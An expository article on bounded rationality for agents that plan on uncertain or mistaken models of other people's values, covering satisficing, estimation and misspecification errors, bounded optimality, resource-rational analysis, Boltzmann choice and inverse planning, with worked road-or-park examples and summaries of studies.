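# Bounded rationality in agents that plan on uncertain or mistaken models of other people's values

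## How an agent that plans on other people's values goes wrong

Bounded rationality is decision making under limits of computation, time and information. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, as shorthand for a theory of choice suited to agents that cannot know or calculate everything. Even an agent that chooses only for itself faces these limits. An agent that plans for or among other people, such as a town council drawing up a transport plan or software booking a family's holiday, must also find out what those people want. The evidence about their values is noisy, since it comes from surveys, complaints, votes and habits, and the model the agent builds from it may be unable to represent what they care about. Researchers disagree about how such an agent should reason,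 and their answers fall into four broad views.

A *planning agent* compares the predicted results of possible courses of action and takes the course it rates best. A *value set* is the weights that a person or group gives to the features of an outcome, such as quiet or convenience. The *social values* in a planning problem are the value sets of the other people or agents the plan affects. A *reward function* expresses a value set as numbers by scoring each outcome or each step toward it. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

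Older software mostly carried out policies that a developer had written in advance. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that AI agents built on large general-purpose models instead generate a new course of action from a goal given in ordinary language. Foster adds that these goals are often under-specified or in conflict, so the agent has to make trade-offs with limited resources.

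Researchers measure how badly a plan turns out by its *planning loss*, which is the true value of the best plan minus the true value of the plan chosen. Both are calculated from the values people actually hold, so an agent may rate its plan highly by its own estimate of those values and still have a large planning loss. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) defines planning loss for a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent estimates the process from data and finds the policy that would be best if the estimate were exact. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all states, between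 the value of the truly optimal policy and the value of the agent's policy, both computed in the real process.

### A road or a park

Suppose a planning agent must decide whether to build a road, lay out a park or do nothing on a strip of empty land next to a neighbourhood. The residents care about access and quiet, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but the agent believes the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. An option's value is the weighted sum of its scores for access and quiet.

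| Option | Access | Quiet | Agent's rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | −8 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| Park | 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent rates the road at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) = 4.6 and builds it. By the residents' own weights the road is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−8) = −0.8, which is worse than leaving the land alone. The park would have been worth 3.4, so the planning loss is 3.4 − (−0.8) = 4.2.

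If the agent believes the residents put weight w on access and 1 − w on quiet, it rates the road at 10w − 8(1 − w), or 18w − 8, and the park at w + 5(1 − w), or 5 − 4w. It therefore chooses the road only when w is greater than 13/22, about 0.59. It never chooses to do nothing, because the park scores above zero at every weight between 0 and 1. An agent that puts the access weight at 0.58 is badly wrong but still chooses the park and loses nothing. An agent that puts it at 0.60 chooses the road and loses 4.2, as much as one that thinks residents care only about access.

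Planning loss therefore stays at zero until the error about values is large enough to change which option the agent ranks first, and then it jumps. Where the jump comes depends on the options available. When two options are closer in true value, a smaller error can make the agent choose the wrong one, but that choice does less harm. If the road were less noisy, with a score of −4 on quiet, the agent would prefer it at any believed weight above 0.5, so a smaller mistake would lead to the wrong choice. But the road would then be worth 1.6 to the residents, and building it would leave them only 1.8 worse off than the better option would.

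Psychologists found a similar tolerance for wrong weights in prediction. Robin Dawes showed in 1979 that a linear formula with crude weights, such as the same weight for every variable, predicts better than clinicians' intuition and often comes close to a formula with optimally fitted weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later researchers commonly found that crude weights predicted better than fitted ones on small data sets. Equal weights would have served the agent well here, since they put the park at 3 and the road at 1. Leaving out a variable is more serious. Dawes also observed that the choice of variables matters more than their weights, which still holds according to the encyclopedia. An agent whose model left out quiet would rate the road at 10 and the park at 1, and no positive weight on access could reverse that order.

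### Good enough instead of best

The agent above is a full optimiser, meaning that it rates every option and takes the top one. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questioned whether anyone chooses this way. The classical theory requires a chooser to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, to rank all the pay-offs consistently, and to know either the outcome of each action or the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Simon knew of no evidence that people make these calculations in situations of any complexity.

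Simon proposed a simpler procedure. The chooser sets an aspiration level, which is the threshold for a satisfactory outcome, and examines alternatives one at a time until one meets it. His example is a man selling his house, who receives offers one after another and takes the first one above the price he has in mind. The threshold can rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, which makes the search likely to end. In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon named the procedure *satisficing*.

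Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save a great deal of computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he worked through two such positions looking only for a line that led to a clearly won game, he had to examine fewer than 100. This was a rough trial, and the result depends on there being enough clearly won positions to find, but it shows why a limited agent might settle for a good option.

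Setting the threshold well is a separate problem. Simon worked out that the optimal acceptance price for the house on any given day equals the sale price the seller can expect if he does not sell that day and sets his later prices optimally. To calculate it, the seller would need nearly complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in and adjusts. Simon thought people could adjust this way and that the results were good enough for a wide range of practical decisions.

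Suppose the planning agent keeps the same mistaken weights but satisfices with a threshold of 2. If it looks at the park first, it rates it 2.2, stops searching, and lays out the park. The residents get 3.4, whereas the full optimiser, with the same beliefs and more work, gave them −0.8. The satisficer did better by luck, because if it had looked at the road first, it would have rated it 4.6 and built it. With a threshold of 3, it would have rejected the park and built the road regardless of the order.

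A satisficer can also be unlucky. An agent that believes the access weight is 0.57 rates the park at 2.72 and the road at 2.26. An optimiser with this belief still makes the right choice, the park, but a satisficer with a threshold of 2 that meets the road first builds it and loses 4.2. Stopping early makes the result depend less on the ranking that a wrong belief about values produces and more on the order of search, but it does not correct the belief.

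Simon had another version of the rule that bears more directly on planning for others. When a group decides, or when one person has several aims with no common measure, he suggested keeping the pay-offs separate, setting a threshold for each, and looking for an option that meets them all. In the example, requiring at least 1 on access and at least 1 on quiet rules out the road and the empty land and leaves the park, and the agent doesn't need to know how residents weigh the two. But someone must still choose the thresholds, based on some view of what residents will put up with, and Simon acknowledged that an option that meets them all may not exist.

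### Three sources of error

The road example doesn't explain how the agent came to have the wrong weights, and an agent with the right weights can also fail. An agent can err because its computation is limited, its observations are noisy or its model is misspecified. Machine-learning theorists make the same division under other names. Analyses of learning systems usually weighed the limits of the candidate models against the limits of the data, and Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* added the effect of computing the answer only approximately. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) defines all three parts. Approximation error is the loss from restricting the candidates to a certain class, estimation error is the loss from fitting a finite sample, and optimisation error is what remains because the algorithm finds only an approximate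 best fit.

**Limited computation** can cause a loss even when the agent knows people's values perfectly. Suppose it has the true weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but appraising a project takes a month and the decision is due in five weeks. It appraises the road, finds it is worth −0.8, runs out of time and leaves the land empty, for a planning loss of 3.4. Not looking far enough ahead is another form of the same error. To isolate it, Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assume an accurate model and study how much an agent loses when its *planning horizon*, how far ahead it looks when comparing plans, is too short for the problem.

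**Noisy observation** means that each piece of evidence about people's values is off by a random amount. Suppose the agent runs a survey in which every answer equals the true access weight of 0.4 plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and acts on the average. With one answer, the agent has about a 26% chance of getting an estimate above 13/22 and building the road. With ten answers the chance is about 2%, and with twenty-five, below one in a thousand. The errors fall on both sides of the true weight, so they tend to cancel out in the average as answers accumulate.

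Jiang and Kulesza's group proved a bound on planning loss with a separate term for each of these two sources. One term comes from planning with a shorter horizon than the true one and doesn't depend on how much data the agent has. The other comes from planning on an estimated model and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the data halves it. In the simulations in *POMRL* (2022), a study of agents that learn to plan over a series of tasks, planning loss was likewise lower with more samples for each state and action.

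That bound has no term for a misspecified model because it assumes the agent estimates a separate probability for every transition from samples of the real process. With enough data, the agent's model can get arbitrarily close to that process. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that the agent knows the true reward function from the start. An agent that plans on other people's values usually has neither advantage.

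**A misspecified model** does not include the truth among the possibilities it allows. Suppose the agent inherits software from a motorway authority that permits only access weights between 0.6 and 1, but the residents' weight is 0.4. As survey answers come in, the agent moves to the permitted weight that fits them best, which is 0.6, and stays there however many more answers it receives. It rates the road at 2.8 and the park at 2.6, so it builds the road.

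This is also why misspecification produces errors in a constant direction. Random noise makes some estimates too high and others too low. But every weight the motorway software permits is above the true one, so every estimate must be too high, whichever residents answer. If ten councils used the software in similar neighbourhoods, they would all overrate access, and their errors would not average out across the region.

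More data can even do harm. Suppose the agent surveys motorists at a junction and treats them as a fair sample of all residents. The motorists' answers have the same random spread as before but centre on 0.65. With one answer, the agent builds the road about 58% of the time, because noise sometimes brings the estimate below 13/22 and so prevents the mistake. With a hundred answers, it builds the road about 98% of the time, because the larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias.

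A misspecified model can still lead to a good plan, because a permanent error about values, like any other error about values, matters only if it is large enough to reverse a choice. If the motorway software had allowed weights from 0.5 upward, data would have helped the agent settle on 0.5, and it would have rated the park at 3 and the road at 1 and chosen correctly.

Reducing one source of error tends to make the others harder to control. Considering a wider class of candidate models of people's values reduces the agent's approximation error, but *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* notes that the agent may then overfit its data, so estimation error can rise. Collecting more data lowers estimation error again, but an equally exact fit is then likely to take more computation.

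Extra computation does not repair a wrong model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) analyses a simple planner that tries out each action by simulating many possible futures and averaging the results. Its bound on the planner's performance separates error in the planning method, which includes the inexactness of averaging a limited number of simulations, from error in the values that the model assigns. Running more simulations gives a more exact average of futures drawn from the same faulty model.

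### Inferring values from choices

People seldom state their weights as numbers, so an agent often has to infer them from what people do. For this it needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's actions follow from that person's values. The simplest would be that people always choose what is best for them, but then a single slip would count as proof of different values. The common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

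P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person becomes nearly certain to pick the best action.

A resident with the true weights values the park at 3.4, doing nothing at 0 and the road at −0.8. At β = 1 the three exponentials are about 29.96, 1 and 0.45, so this resident picks the park about 95% of the time. At β = 0.2, with the same values, the park's share drops to 52%, while doing nothing gets 26% and the road 22%. The model also makes larger mistakes less likely than smaller ones, so the resident picks the road less often than doing nothing.

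An agent that uses this model has to assume a value for β, and a wrong value is a misspecification like any other. Suppose the residents value the park 4.2 points more than the road and vote between them with β = 0.2. About 70% of the votes go to the park. The agent assumes β = 1, under which a gap of 4.2 points would give the park more than 98% of the votes. It therefore concludes that residents value the two options almost equally, with a gap of 0.84, which corresponds to an access weight of about 0.55.

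That is still below 13/22, so the agent lays out the park and the vote seems to have served its purpose. But the false weight stays in the agent's model, and further votes of the same kind make the agent more confident in it. Next year it considers a bus lane that scores 6 on access and −5 on quiet. The residents would value the lane at −0.6, so they would rather have nothing, but the agent estimates its value to them at about 1.1 and builds it.

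## The view that rationality is the best use of limited computation

Some theorists judge an agent against the best program its own machine could run. The planner that spent a month appraising the road knew the residents' values exactly, but it ran out of time, left the land empty and lost 3.4 points. These theorists would ask whether another method, such as a rough ten-day appraisal of each project, could have done better in the same five weeks. They would not fault the planner for failing to appraise every project in full, since five weeks was too short for that.

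In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian reach this standard by rejecting three others. The first is perfect rationality, which requires an agent to maximise expected utility at every instant, where *utility* is the score that a reward function gives to an outcome or a history. Choosing takes computation time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. The second is calculative rationality, which requires an agent to eventually return the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The third is metalevel rationality, which requires an agent to run the best possible sequence of computations before each action. Working out which sequence is best also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

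Russell and Subramanian's remedy is to optimise over programs, because a program is what a designer actually controls. Let M be a machine, **E** a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, **E**) the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on M. The *bounded-optimal* program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run

where argmax means the program that gives the highest value. The definition of perfect rationality takes the same maximum over every conceivable rule from observations to actions, including rules that no program on M could carry out in time. A real machine can always meet the new standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

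The best program depends on time pressure as well as the quality of the answers. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. With a fixed deadline at 8 seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, that procedure finishes only 30% of the time and is worth 0.21, while the 5-second procedure finishes half the time and is worth 0.25. They also simulated a mail sorter that has to put each letter into a bin before the next one arrives. At around six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures outperformed the best single one by about 7% on the same hardware.

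Their proofs cover only simple agents like these, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer ones, so they define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program has this property if speeding up its machine by some constant factor is enough for it to match any other program's worst-case performance in all sufficiently complex environments. Their analysis also keeps the learning algorithm outside the agent, a restriction that later theories such as bounded inductive rationality drop.

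### Counting the cost of thinking

Psychologists have applied the same standard to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask which heuristic, or quick rule for judging and choosing, a person with a given brain should use. Their answer is the heuristic h that maximises

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of running h]

among the heuristics that the brain can execute. The cost is an opportunity cost. It depends on how long the heuristic runs, how much attention and memory it occupies, and what the person could have gained by using them for something else. If a careful comparison of holidays would yield 3.4 points but use up 2 points' worth of an evening, a rule of thumb that yields 2.5 points and costs 0.1 is the better choice.

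The method has five steps. The researcher describes the problem a mental ability solves, assumes a set of basic mental operations and the resources each one uses, derives the algorithm that best trades accuracy against resource use, compares its predictions with behaviour, and revises the assumptions where the predictions fail. Some behaviour that seems irrational then turns out to be a good use of limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 proof by Caplin and colleagues that Simon's rule of satisficing, with an adjustable threshold, is the best strategy for certain problems in which gathering information takes resources.

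Other results fit less well. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than would best balance speed and accuracy. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the approach as a way to build models of the mind, not as a complete theory. The last step also lets a researcher explain a misfit by changing either the assumed problem or the assumed effort of computation, so a good fit supports the two assumptions only in combination. Resource-rational contractualism, an account of norms and agreements, extends the trade-off between accuracy and effort to moral judgement.

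### Boltzmann choice as a result

Boltzmann rationality was first used in this subject as an assumption about how people err, but it can also be derived as the best behaviour for an agent that must use resources to process information. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) motivates this on the grounds that every decision-maker is a physical system, so it cannot process information without changing its physical state, which uses resources.

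Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of the event that remains, rarer events cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing four equally likely options to two and then to one takes two steps of probability 1/2, which together equal one step of probability 1/4. The cost c must therefore satisfy c(pq) = c(p) + c(q), and under these assumptions only a logarithm does:

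c(p) = −(1/β) log p

The parameter β sets the exchange rate between information and utility. A large β means that thinking is cheap.

A decision begins with *prior* probabilities p₀, the chances with which the agent would take each action without thinking, and ends with probabilities p. The average cost of moving from one to the other is (1/β) KL(p‖p₀). KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all actions of p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)), and it is zero when thinking changes nothing. The agent chooses p to maximise

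E[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

At the best p, the agent cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. The marginal gain, net of cost, must then be the same number λ for every action. Differentiating with respect to p(x) gives

U(x) − (1/β)[log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1] = λ

and rearranging gives

log(p(x)/p₀(x)) = βU(x) − βλ − 1

Taking exponentials turns the right-hand side into exp(βU(x)) times a factor that is the same for every action. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, that factor is 1/Z:

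p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) over all actions

This is the maximum because the objective is concave, so it has a single peak. When all actions are equally likely beforehand, p₀ cancels and leaves the Boltzmann rule.

In the strip-of-land example, an agent does better by accepting some chance of error, because eliminating it would add more to the computation penalty than to the expected value. The true values are 3.4 for the park, 0 for doing nothing and −0.8 for the road, with equal priors and β = 1. Choosing the park with certainty gives a value of 3.4 and a penalty of log 3, about 1.10, for a net 2.30. The Boltzmann rule chooses the park about 95% of the time, which gives an expected value of 3.23 and a penalty of 0.88, for a net 2.35.

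Ortega and Braun also connect β to a simple kind of search. An agent draws options at random, remembers the best so far and stops when its resources run out. The number of draws acts like β, because more draws make the agent more likely to find the best option, though each extra draw helps less. In one example with ten possible values and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it was best to stop after about 35 draws.

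The prior strongly affects what such an agent does. Suppose a council has always built roads, and without further thought would build one 90% of the time and choose each of the other options 5% of the time. It now has the residents' true values. At β = 1 it builds the park 77% of the time, but at β = 0.2 it builds the road 84% of the time. Under the usual Boltzmann model, with equal priors, the road would be its least likely choice. Limited computation can therefore bias an agent's errors toward its habits.

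The same rule can also be derived without considering computation. Ortega and Braun note that the economist Daniel McFadden derived Boltzmann choice by adding random noise of a particular form to each option's utility and having the agent pick the option with the highest total. Choices that fit the formula therefore do not by themselves show whether an agent saved effort or misjudged the options.

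### Whose utility the best program serves

An old objection to all these theories is that finding the best option under constraints is harder than finding it without them, so an agent that cannot solve the easier problem cannot solve the harder one. Russell and Subramanian give the task to a designer, who looks for a good program before the agent runs. Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, development and learning have already found good heuristics for most human decisions. Ortega and Braun's agent searches until it has to stop, and an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off.

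These answers meet the objection by moving the optimisation away from the moment of choice, and all of them take the utility function as given. Russell and Subramanian treat it as external to the agent, part of the problem the designer has to solve. Lieder and Griffiths use the person's own utility, and Ortega and Braun's U can be any function. The theories guarantee the best achievable result as measured by the function the agent uses, but not that this function matches the values of anyone else the agent affects.

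Extra computation can even leave those people worse off. The table shows results for the road-or-park agent with its mistaken weights of 0.7 and 0.3, equal priors and Ortega and Braun's rule, before subtracting the penalty for computation.

| β | Chance of building the road | Agent's expected rating | Residents' expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no thinking) | 33% | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 2.96 | 0.65 |
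| 1 | 91% | 4.36 | −0.45 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 4.60 | −0.80 |

The agent does better at every step by its own measure, and the residents do worse, because the agent's favourite option is the one the residents like least. If the agent put the access weight at 0.55, its favourite would be the park, and unlimited computation would give the residents the full 3.4.

A defender of bounded optimality can reply that the designer should use the residents' utility function and let the program spend some of its time finding out what they want. The definition allows this, but it assumes a lot, because someone must then be able to score programs by the residents' values. Russell and Subramanian prove that an agent can learn its decision procedures from trial episodes and, with high probability, end up within ε + 2ε_q of the best program, where ε is the error in the learned procedures and ε_q the error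 in estimating how good they are. But their learning algorithm observes the utility of every trial episode, whereas a council observes only complaints and votes.

### Errors that grow and errors that stay the same size

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent that starts out nearly optimal may not stay so if it can rewrite itself. At each step, the agent takes an action in the world and chooses the policy it will follow at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ below 1, the agent's total discounted utility from any point onward is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

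Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved that being able to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges its future by its present utility function. Tětek and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect rationality in four ways. The table gives the worst-case loss from a given step onward. The examples use γ = 0.99, except where the agent discounts wrongly.

| Fault | Definition | Worst-case loss | Example |
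|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | Each choice is worth at most ε less than the best one, counting all its discounted consequences | At step t, ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.01 at step 1, about 1.5 at step 501, 100 from step 918 |
| Wrong values | The utility function is off by at most ε at any step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | The agent's probability for any event in its next observation is off by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 99.5 |
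| Wrong discounting | The agent uses a factor γ below the correct factor Γ | Formula below | γ = 0.98, Γ = 0.99: about 42 |

For the impatient agent, let k be −1/log₂ γ rounded up, which is the number of steps it takes for a reward to lose half its weight in the agent's eyes. The bound is

(Γ^k + Γ^(k−1) − 1)/(1 − Γ) − Γ^(k−1) × (γ^k + γ^(k−1) − 1)/(γ^(k−1)(1 − γ))

Only the loss from imperfect choice depends on the time t, so only that loss can grow over time. It can grow because an agent that chooses imperfectly may make any choice that loses at most ε when discounted to today, and discounting gives little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent may adopt a policy that will earn nothing from step 918 onward, because the resulting loss is 100 when measured at step 918 but slightly less than 0.01 when discounted to today.

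An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong values will not switch to a policy that is worse by its own utility function, and its error about values does not grow. An error of ε per step adds up to ε/(1 − γ) over the discounted future. The agent can overrate its chosen plan by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so the chosen plan can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

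An agent whose predictions of what will happen next are off by one percentage point can lose nearly all the achievable value over a horizon of about a hundred steps. Tětek and colleagues show that their bound for wrong beliefs is within a factor of two of the true worst case. The bound for wrong values guarantees a small loss only when ε is small. An agent that ignores something people care about, as the planner without a variable for quiet did, might misjudge the value of a step by 0.5, and the bound is then 100, the largest possible loss. Faults with the same ε in the table are not equally serious, because the ε for imperfect choice covers the whole discounted future, while the ε for wrong values applies to each step.

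These are worst cases in a model where the agent can change itself in any way at any time and nobody outside can correct it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will decline this far. If the agent's principals themselves discount the future at the rate γ, the loss never exceeds ε by their standard. The loss becomes a serious problem when designers discount the future only to make the computation manageable, but the people affected care about what happens later.

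### Whether limited planners err independently

If limited computation causes random errors, a majority vote among several planners who know the facts should cancel most of them, as long as the planners' mistakes are independent. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) test this idea in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* on "System One" models, which choose an agent's next action from a list in a single pass without writing out any reasoning. The tasks come from simulated households and games, customer-service policies, tool use, web browsing and coding. Each task states its goal, so the models do not have to guess what anyone values.

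For each of 19,663 situations, Li and colleagues asked systems for the next action and, separately, asked factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had worked. Of 17 fast systems, 14 were competent, meaning they chose correctly more than half the time and could process enough of the questions. In 53,382 cases, one of these 14 answered every factual question correctly and still chose the wrong action. If their errors were independent, shuffling each system's cases among similar situations should barely change how often they fail together. Before shuffling, 56% of the cases were in situations where at least seven of the 14 systems failed in this way, compared with 16% after. All 14 failed on the same 141 situations, compared with none expected from shuffling, so a vote among them would not have helped there.

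Some of this overlap may have other causes. Six of the 14 systems are versions of one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, so they may have inherited the same weaknesses. The answer key was also too strict in places. In three simulators, between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the listed ones, and good systems that share an unlisted answer will appear to fail together. Boltzmann choice also predicts that every planner will make more errors where the options are close in value.

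A further experiment avoids the last two problems. Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations, each with an ordered list of rules, exactly one correct action, and factual questions whose answers determined that action. JEV, a commercial System One model, always chose correctly when it received a plain list of eight facts, four of them irrelevant to the rules, instead of the record of events. When it had to work from the record, it chose correctly 79% of the time. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped the first applicable rule and followed a later one that also applied, and in 103 it acted on a true fact that the rules did not mention. These errors are biased in particular directions, like those of the council with a habit of building roads. Ortega and Braun's formula can represent such a bias through p₀, but the usual Boltzmann model with equal priors cannot.

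The most effective remedy supports Russell and Subramanian's emphasis on programs. When Li and colleagues asked JEV for each fact separately and used ordinary code to apply the rules to its answers, accuracy rose from 79% to 99.6% with the same model. The method worked because the rules were explicit. On a sample of the original situations, giving JEV the correct answers to the factual questions added only 4 points. On a set of household tasks, giving it the next sub-goal added 16 points, which suggests that it often missed a planning step.

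Deliberation helped, but only in part. GPT-6.1, a model that reasons before it answers, chose correctly in 88% of the 19,663 situations, compared with 81% for the best fast system. It cost about 73 times as much per situation as JEV. Because GPT-6.1 is also a different model, reasoning may not account for the whole gain. It was right in 40% of the 141 situations that all 14 fast systems got wrong. Of the errors it made with the facts right, 62% were in situations where at least three of the fast systems had failed in the same way.

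## The view that an agent should infer people's values and their limits together

People's mistakes tend to follow patterns, and an observer that knows the pattern can often work out what a person wanted. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer that treats each cigarette as a random mistake will eventually conclude that this person values smoking. It may predict the person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. If it allows for temptation, it can explain the same behaviour and still believe that the person wants to quit.

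Supporters of this view want a planning agent to observe what people do and estimate their values together with the limits on how well they pursue them. The agent can then learn about both from people's mistakes. If someone walks up to a locked door, turns round and goes to fetch a key, the detour shows poor planning, but it also shows that the person wants something behind the door.

### From a choice back to a value set

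Planning goes from values to actions, and *inverse planning* goes from actions back to values. The observer starts with a behavioural model that gives the probability of each action for any combination of values and limits, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(values, limits | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, limits) × P(values, limits)

The last term is the probability the observer assigned to each combination beforehand. When the aim is to recover a reward function, researchers usually call the method inverse reinforcement learning.

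Suppose the planning agent sees a resident choose the road over the park and the empty land. It knows that the resident's weight on access is either 0.4 or 0.7, and it considers the two equally likely. The Boltzmann rule gives the chance of this choice in each case:

| | Access weight 0.4 | Access weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.4% | 90.8% |
| β = 0.2 | 22.3% | 49.6% |

If the agent assumes β = 1, the probability of the higher weight is 90.8/(90.8 + 1.4), or about 98%. If it assumes β = 0.2, the probability is 49.6/(49.6 + 22.3), or 69%, because an unreliable chooser with a weight of 0.4 picks the road fairly often. An agent that considers both values of β equally likely adds up each column and gets 140.4/(140.4 + 23.7), or about 86%. If β is really 0.2, an agent that assumes β = 1 overrates the resident's reliability and is overconfident, since it is 98% sure of something that the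 evidence makes only 69% likely.

The agent can also learn about β from the resident's choices. Suppose the resident answers the same question a month later and picks the park. Reliable choosers seldom switch, so the agent now puts 75% probability on β = 0.2, and its confidence in the weight of 0.7 falls to 64%. An agent that assumed β = 1 throughout would still be 85% sure of that weight. Either agent prefers the road only if it is at least 64% sure of the 0.7 weight, so the first is almost indifferent between the road and the park, while the second builds the road.

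β covers only random mistakes. Suppose instead that β is known to be 1 but half of all residents wrongly believe the road will carry no traffic, so they expect it to score 0 on quiet. To a mistaken resident with a weight of 0.4, the road seems worth 4 and the park 3.4, and this resident picks the road 64% of the time. An agent that allows for the false belief is only 74% sure of the higher weight after seeing one choice of the road, compared with 98% before. It also learns that if the weight is 0.4, the resident is almost certainly wrong about the traffic, which gives it a reason to mention the traffic before building anything.

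### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues built an observer that allows for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They model inconsistency with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and one step per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. Thirty days earlier, the $110 is worth about $3.44 and the $100 about $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

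People who discount this way may or may not foresee that their preferences will shift. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but doughnuts tempt them when they are nearby. Alice is *naive*, which means she expects her future self to weigh things as she does now. She takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. Beth is *sophisticated*, which means she foresees the temptation, and she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

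The observer considers combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, random noise and type of planner, and updates them all together. From Alice's walk, it concludes that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have resisted the doughnuts. Her mistake puts both a lower and an upper limit on how much more she values the café, which a direct walk there would not have done.

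In a harder case, the same person goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The observer assigns a 59% probability to a preference for the café, while a version without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% chose the café. The result is weak because the 7-point margin of error included an even split. It also compares the observer with other people's intuitions, which may be wrong about what the walker wants. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard.

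### Planning on a limited budget

Someone with accurate beliefs and no temptations can still fail by not thinking far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model such a person in four steps:

1. The person has one goal from a list of possible goals.
2. When the current plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, the person draws a random search budget, looks for a route to the goal until the budget is spent, and adopts a partial plan that leads to a promising point along the way.
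3. The person carries out the next action in the plan.
4. The world changes, and the observer sees the result, possibly with some error.

The budget is the number of situations the person can examine. Medium budgets are the most common, since very long plans take a lot of effort and very short ones don't help. The search is also imperfect, because the person examines a situation with a probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the remaining cost, and γ sets the amount of randomness. This is the Boltzmann formula again, now applied to how people search for a plan instead of how they choose each action.

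The observer infers a person's goal and plan from their actions. It keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the person's latest action. It extends a guessed plan only when the person has acted beyond the end of it. A standard Boltzmann observer must work out the value of every situation for every possible goal before it can interpret any action.

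Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their observer with two Boltzmann observers on four tasks. One Boltzmann observer had to sample situations at random because there were too many to cover. The other received the person's whole path in advance, which no real observer could have, so that it could focus its calculations there. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first when three quarters of the path was visible.

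| Task | Possible goals | Budget-limited model | Boltzmann, random sampling | Boltzmann, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems behind locked doors | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

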